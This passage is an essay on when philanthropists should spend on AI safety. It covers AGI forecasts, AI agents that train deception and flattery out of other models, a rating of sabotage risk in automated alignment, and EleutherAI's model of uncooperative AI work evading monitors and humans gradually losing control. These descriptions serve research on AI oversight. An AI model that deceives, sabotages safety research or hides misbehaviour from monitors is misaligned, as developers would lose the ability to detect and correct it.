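| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2030 | 2040 | 2072 |
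| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The latest forecast is close to the model's shortest timelines, which put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030. With those timelines and a medium safety problem, the model's recommended spending rate is 30% a year, compared with 12% for a 2040 median. But that 30% was for a funder in 2022, eight years before the median date, and a funder in 2026 has about four years left. The closest published run is Cook's from December 2022, which used a median of 2027, then five years away.

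None of this proves the 2022 forecast wrong. It gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, so AGI arriving that year would be mildly surprising at most. The forecast is also an unstable substitute for an observation, since the median moved three years later during 2025 and then most of the way back. There is some reason to trust the earlier dates more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, whose 2021 estimates of the movement's wealth went into the model, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, by a small margin.

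The date also depends on what counts as AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, contrasts two from 2026. The State of AI Report predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The expert panel LEAP gives a median date of 2050 and defines AGI as beating the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

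A similar problem arises within a single website, Metaculus. Its users expect a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months after that. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in early 2030, about ten months before the median date for the kind of general AI that the spending model used. Medians don't add exactly, and fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, but taking the input from a different question could give a noticeably different schedule. A timing model needs the date after which more safety research can no longer change the outcome, and none of these definitions was written to identify that date.

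### Research that other people pay for

The modellers had named outside research as their biggest omission, and by 2026 much more of it was visible. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that alignment researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had joined with the startup Timaeus to form a nonprofit called Sequent. AI companies also run their own safety teams. Spending on these teams should be measurable, but the Anthropic filing that Gan used gives no figure for safety alone.

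The size of this outside spending matters because returns diminish. Suppose the 2022 equation is applied to everyone's research spending combined. If nobody else spends anything, a funder that doubles its research budget increases that year's research by 23%. If others spend ten times as much as the funder, doubling its budget adds only 2.6%.

Cook and Corlouer suggested two stopgaps. A user can let the research stock grow by itself, in proportion to its size, though this soon produces an explosion of research. The user can also raise the discount rate to represent the chance that somebody else solves the problem first, which speeds up the recommended spending. They also wrote that the equation could include a separate term for outside research, but they didn't try it.

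Adding a term for outside research could change the schedule in either direction. Like last-minute work after a fire alarm, outside research makes the funder's own research more valuable on the lower half of the success curve and less valuable on the upper half. So even a funder who knew exactly how much AI companies spend on safety might not know whether to speed up or slow down without also knowing which half of the curve applies.

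### AI agents as safety researchers

The 2022 model treats safety research as independent of AI capabilities. Cook and Corlouer knew that AI assistants might speed up the research, but expected that leaving this out would have little effect. By 2026 there was direct evidence of a speed-up, at least for some kinds of work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct bad behaviour in other AI models. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. It would then train a small open model for about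 30 minutes and share the score with the other agents.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They took a geometric mean across several tests, so a method that brought no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also banned copying behaviour from a stronger model and kept one test hidden from the agents.

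The agents' best method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

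The comparison is biased towards the agents because people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which is fairer evidence of what they can do alone.

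In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This test is closer to the case that matters for AGI, in which an existing model has to help make its successor safe.

To see what the results could mean for spending, take the study's prices. It paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training. If an hour of each were worth the same, a dollar would buy 37.5 times as much labour from agents. With the 2022 exponent of 0.3, the same budget would then produce

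37.5^0.3 ≈ 3

times as much research. If research became three times as productive in some later year and nothing else changed, the model's spending rule would raise the best budget for that year nearly fivefold. Cheap AI labour could therefore be a strong reason to save, unless AGI arrives before the funder can use it. Cook had assumed something close to the reverse for the last months before AGI, when he expected extra money to buy almost no extra research.

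Nobody has measured how many agent hours equal a human hour, so the factor of three only illustrates how sensitive the schedule is to that number. Nobody has measured how the factor will change from year to year either, and this is the parameter missing from the 2022 model. But the study shows that the factor is well above one for some problems with clear tests.

### Judging research without a clear test

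Much safety research has no score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which safety proposals were better. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final set of 92 pairs included only judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence. By the study's estimate, a human expert would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. The best model agreed 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the model's lead over chance is only about two standard errors.

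*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could be dangerous even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. When neither people nor agents can check a piece of research reliably, both may miss the same error and conclude that a system is safe. The 2022 model leaves out this mistake because it assumes the funder always knows the size of the research stock. If a funder believes the chance of success is 90% when it is 50%, more research on the logistic curve is almost three times as valuable as the funder thinks.

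The two kinds of evidence cannot be averaged into one speed-up, because AI's overall effect depends on whether easily tested research can replace hard-to-judge research. The 2022 model's formula for combining research and influence can show how much this matters. In an example where the two types of research have equal weight and start at one unit each, AI multiplies easily tested research by ten and leaves hard-to-judge research unchanged.

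| How well one kind replaces the other | Rise in total preparedness |
|---|---|
| Perfectly (k = 1) | 5.5 times |
| As well as research replaces influence by default (k = 0.3) | 3.8 times |
| Hardly at all (k = −10) | 7% |

Neither study measures k. If judgment is the bottleneck, the agents could become far better at the tasks that Chen and colleagues set and still add almost nothing to safety. The 2022 model has a single research stock, so a user could not represent this by changing a parameter and would have to add a second stock.

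### Which research speeds up first

AI can also speed up capability research, which would bring AGI closer. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of that year. If safety research speeds up only two years later, the funder's cheap labour may come too late.

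*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The author rated five areas of capability research and five of safety research on seven factors, from 1 to 10. A higher rating means AI can speed up the area more easily. The ratings combine the author's judgment with the judgments of three AI models. The table shows the average rating for each group.

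| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Routine work more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

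The author says the conclusion is sensitive to the weights, which readers can test using the published numbers. Capability research stays ahead when any one factor is removed, but removing clear feedback shrinks its lead from 1.24 points to less than 0.1. Reversing the order by changing a single weight would require more than doubling the weight on being limited by labour. A commenter who first read the table as an unweighted average thought the result came almost entirely from the risk of sabotage. The author replied that removing that factor didn't change the answer, and the commenter withdrew the point.

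This is a simple weighted average of guesses, so the criticism that models only restate their assumptions applies to it more strongly than to most timing models. It is still useful for finding the disagreement. The tasks that Chen and colleagues automated also differed from the judgments in *TASTE* in having clear feedback.

The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Once AI models can do week-long tasks, a company needs long, slow tests to find out whether a new model is better. This could hold up capability research, while much safety research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could instead improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try many ideas because each took half an hour to test, but serious failures might appear only when an AI works for days. Measuring how long useful experiments take in both fields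 would help to settle this, and researchers could start before AGI arrives.

### Rerunning the 2022 model

Because the model records its inputs, readers can see which ones need to change. One man's fortune made up more than half of the assumed capital, which a prose recommendation to spend faster would not have revealed. Anyone with the code can enter a smaller sum. The result is harder to guess without running the model, because less money and slower growth both lowered early spending in the original tests, while an earlier arrival of AGI raised it. Those tests mostly changed one input at a time, so their effects can't simply be added.

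Cook reran the model twice in the weeks after FTX failed, but for other purposes, once for the Monte Carlo simulation in late November and once for the comparison of timelines in December. For the comparison, Cook kept the other inputs as previously described, which would include the $4 billion. Cook did not report from either run what the funder should do with the money that was left.

Cook later told Trammell that he hoped to publish a follow-up with corrections that also assumed lower funding and shorter timelines. In a subsequent comment about giving when AGI seems close, he wrote that he had not computed results with a corrected treatment of spending after a fire alarm. That correction has become more important since 2022, because he and Corlouer had told users to use the fire alarm setting to represent AI that speeds up safety research.

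## Decisions that timing models have influenced

A funder could have spent faster because of the 2022 model without mentioning it, or for some other reason. The best evidence of influence is a document showing that someone used a model's output while the decision was still open. If a funder cites a model only after deciding, the model may have served only as a justification, as with the forecast behind AI 2027. Models can also change what people research or discuss without changing what anyone spends, and often there is no trace of their influence. Even a documented decision shows that someone learned from a model only if that person can identify what changed the plan.

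### A spending rate for global health

The clearest record of a timing model influencing a decision concerns funding for malaria nets and clean water, not existential risk. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much to give to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million, but a fall in share prices cut its available assets by about 40%.

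Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, describe the rough Monte Carlo model Open Philanthropy used. In the model, the funder sets a minimum amount of good per dollar and funds every grant that meets it over the next 50 years. With the best minimum, it spends 8% to 10% of the remaining money for this kind of work each year. After allowing for GiveWell's unexpectedly good new opportunities, they found that the model was consistent with giving $250 million to $450 million that year, and Open Philanthropy committed $350 million.

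The model therefore counted against spending the original $500 million, but not against repeating the previous year's $300 million. Almost any funder would have cut back after losing 40% of its assets, so the model mainly helped decide how much to cut. According to Berger and Favaloro's own analysis, spending $100 million too much or too little would have reduced their impact only slightly.

Their framework also implies that when money runs short, funders should cut the most from work that is easy to expand. In their example, the first $10 million for a bednet charity does 1,100 units of good per dollar and the next $10 million does 1,000. For a charity researching malaria treatments, the figures are 2,000 and 500. If the funder loses money and raises its bar for funding from 950 to 1,050 units per dollar, it drops the second bednet grant but doesn't change the research budget.

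The 2022 plan did not last. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy committed $300 million for the three years from 2023 to 2025, an average of $100 million a year. It then reversed course. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that sum on top of $1 billion for 2026. Reid expects far more philanthropic money for such programmes in the coming years, and wants to fund good opportunities now and develop others for later donors. A timing model can represent this reasoning, but anyone who expects donations to grow that much could reach it without one.

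### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a fund that might hold donations for centuries. *Long term investment fund at Founders Pledge* (2020) credits the idea largely to recent research, especially Trammell's early work on patient philanthropy and a forum post by MacAskill. At the time, Founders Pledge had only just begun to investigate, but it already thought such a fund would more likely than not be among the best giving opportunities it knew of.

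It then built its own model, described in Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), to compare investing for ten years with giving today:

impact ratio = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money will still go to excellent projects in ten years. In the model, investing had a 70% chance of doing more good than giving now, and its impact was nine times as large on average. The 90% range for that ratio was 0.1 to almost 40.

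A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 2 and a mean of about 10. So in the typical case, the money roughly doubles and little else changes. The ninefold average comes from a small chance that researchers will discover much better things to fund. Founders Pledge based this chance on a survey of experts, many of whom saw a meaningful probability of a more than tenfold improvement. It warned that the survey had important limitations.

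Before launching the fund in late 2021, Founders Pledge called this research "key" to its decision, and its *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) confirms that the report was the basis for the launch. This is good evidence that a model influenced the decision, but the model was not Trammell's. His work prompted the investigation, but his argument that patient funders should save because others spend too soon relates to a consideration that Founders Pledge discusses separately from its calculation. The most striking number came from the expert survey. Founders Pledge's early optimism also makes it hard to know whether a less favourable number would have stopped the project.

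The model did not determine the fund's size. In *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge calls its growth targets somewhat arbitrary and gives practical reasons for them. For example, $10 million is roughly where a fund can start buying shares in private companies. In 2024 Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach that amount within a couple of years, but its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page now lists about $3.25 million. The fund's four published grants total just under $12,000. The largest, for $5,393, went to METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, partly to inform decisions about the timing of AI safety work.

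Small grants are what the fund's founders intended until an exceptional opportunity appears. But by 2024 some donors were reconsidering patience because they expected advanced AI sooner. The formula can show what their decision depends on. Let p be the chance that saved money becomes useless within ten years, and assume that it is independent of the other factors. Saving then does more good on average if

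9 × (1 − p) > 1

so whenever p is below 89%. Without the small chance of enormous discoveries, the ratio is about 2, and saving is better only if p is below 50%. Two donors who both put p at 60% should therefore make opposite choices if only one of them believes in those discoveries. Founders Pledge advised donors worried about AI to split their money between this fund and one that spends now.

Several people outside Founders Pledge also told Cotton-Barratt that patient philanthropy had persuaded them to save. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* thinks that too few people listened, and that following Trammell's advice might have preserved much of the FTX money. The advice would have worked only if someone had moved the money out of Bankman-Fried's companies before they failed.

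### How funders of AI safety choose

A commenter on Dickens's 2021 model thought that Open Philanthropy chose its spending rate based on whether it could find good projects, not on AI timelines. This is one person's view, and Berger and Favaloro's account covers only global health, but their example of the research charity shows how the view could be right. If most AI safety projects are far above or far below the funding bar, moderate changes in wealth or timelines will barely affect spending.

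Dickens replied that the best rate would still matter if the field could grow. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, is consistent with both views, because a funder short of good projects has reason to create more. A policy of funding every good project also involves an implicit judgment about timing, because the funder must set a bar for what counts as good enough, and the right bar depends on what the same money could do later.

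The choice of spending rate now involves far more money than it did in 2022. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion, and treats spending of around 10% a year as plausible. The 10% figure is a forecast of what donors will do rather than a calculation of the best rate. At that size, each percentage point is worth $4 billion a year, more than eight times the yearly budget that the 2022 model recommended for a medium safety problem and a 2040 median.

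Much of this money depends on the share prices of a few AI companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depended on two stock-market listings. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen's first question, written for an October strategy summit, was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter suggested that a crash might be tolerable because money for AI safety would also be worth less in that world.

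If savings collapse mainly in worlds where AI slows down and safety work is less urgent, saving is less risky than the chance of a crash alone implies. Saving is a much worse plan if they could also collapse while AI keeps advancing. The main 2022 model cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that savings never lose value.

MacAskill and Manifund disagree about how fast to give. According to Manifund, MacAskill's draft estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund recommends 30% to 50%. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* describes MacAskill's case as early-stage research. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson think investments in AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, but that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

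With tenfold growth, the threshold from the two-period example rises to 90%, so a donor should save something unless money is at least 90% likely to come too late. Manifund instead measures impact by a donor's share of all philanthropic funding, and it expects that share to shrink, so it sees no reason to wait. The two sides can agree about investment returns and still disagree about saving. Resolving that disagreement requires knowing whether other donors' money makes a given donor's money less useful, and by how much.

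MacAskill worries that his argument might fail if philanthropists can learn to spend well only through years of experience, which AI cannot speed up. Manifund thinks this is true of new organisations, which need time to find out what works and earn trust. People also disagree about the goal. One commenter on Manifund's post explained that MacAskill expects surviving futures to differ enormously in value, so he cares more about reaching a very good one than about preventing extinction. A model that maximises the probability of survival would leave out how good the surviving futures are.

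### Why a missing record proves little

No document yet connects a major funder's AI safety budget to the 2022 model. The Center on Long-Term Risk published the model, but that does not show that the Center used it to guide spending. The published results also do not directly answer the narrower question about AI-caused suffering that Cook began with.

Finding no document that shows a timing model influenced a funder is only weak evidence that none did, because funders rarely publish their reasons. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a model influenced a particular funder. If influenced funders document it 20% of the time, finding no document lowers that probability to 44%. If they document it 90% of the time, the probability falls to 9%. Outsiders could easily have missed Open Philanthropy's model for global health, which Berger and Favaloro had not yet published when they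 described it in a few paragraphs and footnotes of a post about charity funding.

Models can also influence decisions through personal connections. Max Daniel, who sits on the Patient Philanthropy Fund's committee with Trammell, worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk before joining Open Philanthropy. These roles give him many opportunities to pass ideas along, but they don't show that he used any of these models in making grants. Gan's work on computing power has had less time to spread, and a company that used it might not reveal how it divides its chips.

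Earlier models' influence on later research is easier to trace. Cook and Corlouer cite Trammell's work and a 2020 contribution by Sjir Hoeijmakers, who led Founders Pledge's research on patient giving. They built their model partly because earlier researchers had given too little attention to AI timelines and the difficulty of safety.

### Ord's advice without an optimiser

Ord still gives advice about timing, but without computing a best schedule. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he puts his median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may be betting too heavily on one. He asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to plan a portfolio of work that includes new research fields, organisations and training.

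After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Toby Ord thought there was no time for another book to matter. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving first, so the risk of being too late removes only 20% of a new book's expected value. Ord says this estimate changed his mind, but he doesn't say that he has decided to write another book.

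The calculation leaves out Ord's extra multiplier for direct work in a neglected field. If neglect doubles the value of direct work, a book must do 2.5 times as much good as that work would do without the multiplier, instead of 1.25 times. Cotton-Barratt had pointed out this effect to Ord before publishing any formulas, so Ord's advice includes it more because of a conversation than because of a formal model.

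### What modellers say they learned

Some modellers mainly learned how much timing matters. Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, used stochastic dynamic programming, which handles uncertain returns by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Depending on the cause, the best strategy beat spending at a constant rate by 19% to 29%. Irlam concluded that spending strategies were only moderately important, and that the greatest obstacle was not knowing the discount rate. Berger and Favaloro likewise found that a large error in one year's budget did little harm, and Cook found that small changes in confidence about timelines hardly mattered. A funder who learned this might reasonably stop worrying about the exact spending rate and leave its budget unchanged.

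Dickens applied his 2026 model to his own money, which gave him a direct reason to get the answer right. But he had assumed an even spread of donations, so he could not use the calculation to judge whether an even spread was wise.

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a mathematical model of how to keep control of AI because it found the question too hard to settle in words. Better AI can help people detect misbehaviour, but it can also get better at hiding it. The model estimates how much more effort monitoring would need, but it has no spending schedule, so it isn't a timing model. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI, at a rate EleutherAI calls leakage.

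In a simplified version of its equations, both kinds of work reproduce equally well and correcting uncooperative work makes it cooperative. Let k be the leakage rate, O the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have learned to correct, and q the uncooperative share of AI labour. Once human labour is negligible, q settles where

q / (1 − q) = k × (1 − O) / O

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the full model settles at about 25% uncooperative work, above its high-risk threshold of 10%. Halving leakage would bring the share just below 10%, because less uncooperative work also produces fewer ways to evade detection, which raises O. The simplified formula gives 14% for the same change if O is held constant. Tripling the effort on monitoring would have a similar effect to halving leakage in the full model. Achieving this through faster corrections alone would require about six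 times the present rate. Even extremely fast corrections would leave about 8%, because developers can correct only what they have detected.

EleutherAI also tested whether observed misbehaviour could serve as a warning. In its simulations, 35% of futures ended well. The share was 60% among futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI and human labour contributed equally, and 29% among those where it was higher. But for every good future there was a bad one whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's, so a low rate could never prove that AI was safe. These percentages depend on the ranges that EleutherAI chose for its inputs.

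Another of EleutherAI's conclusions is closer to a restatement of its assumptions. In its model, people lose control to AI gradually, with no decisive moment of handover. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is partly because the model holds rates such as leakage constant, and that a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure.

The exercise also led to a practical proposal to preserve old AI models, the settings in which people used them, and the tests of their behaviour. Researchers could then apply new tests to an old model and estimate how much misbehaviour the original tests missed. EleutherAI's model predicts that newer tests will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model, and Anthropic's published test results support this. The archive would help estimate leakage, which is one of the most important inputs and can't be observed directly. An AI company could start an archive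 without accepting the 25% figure, but it would have to start before the old models and tests disappear.
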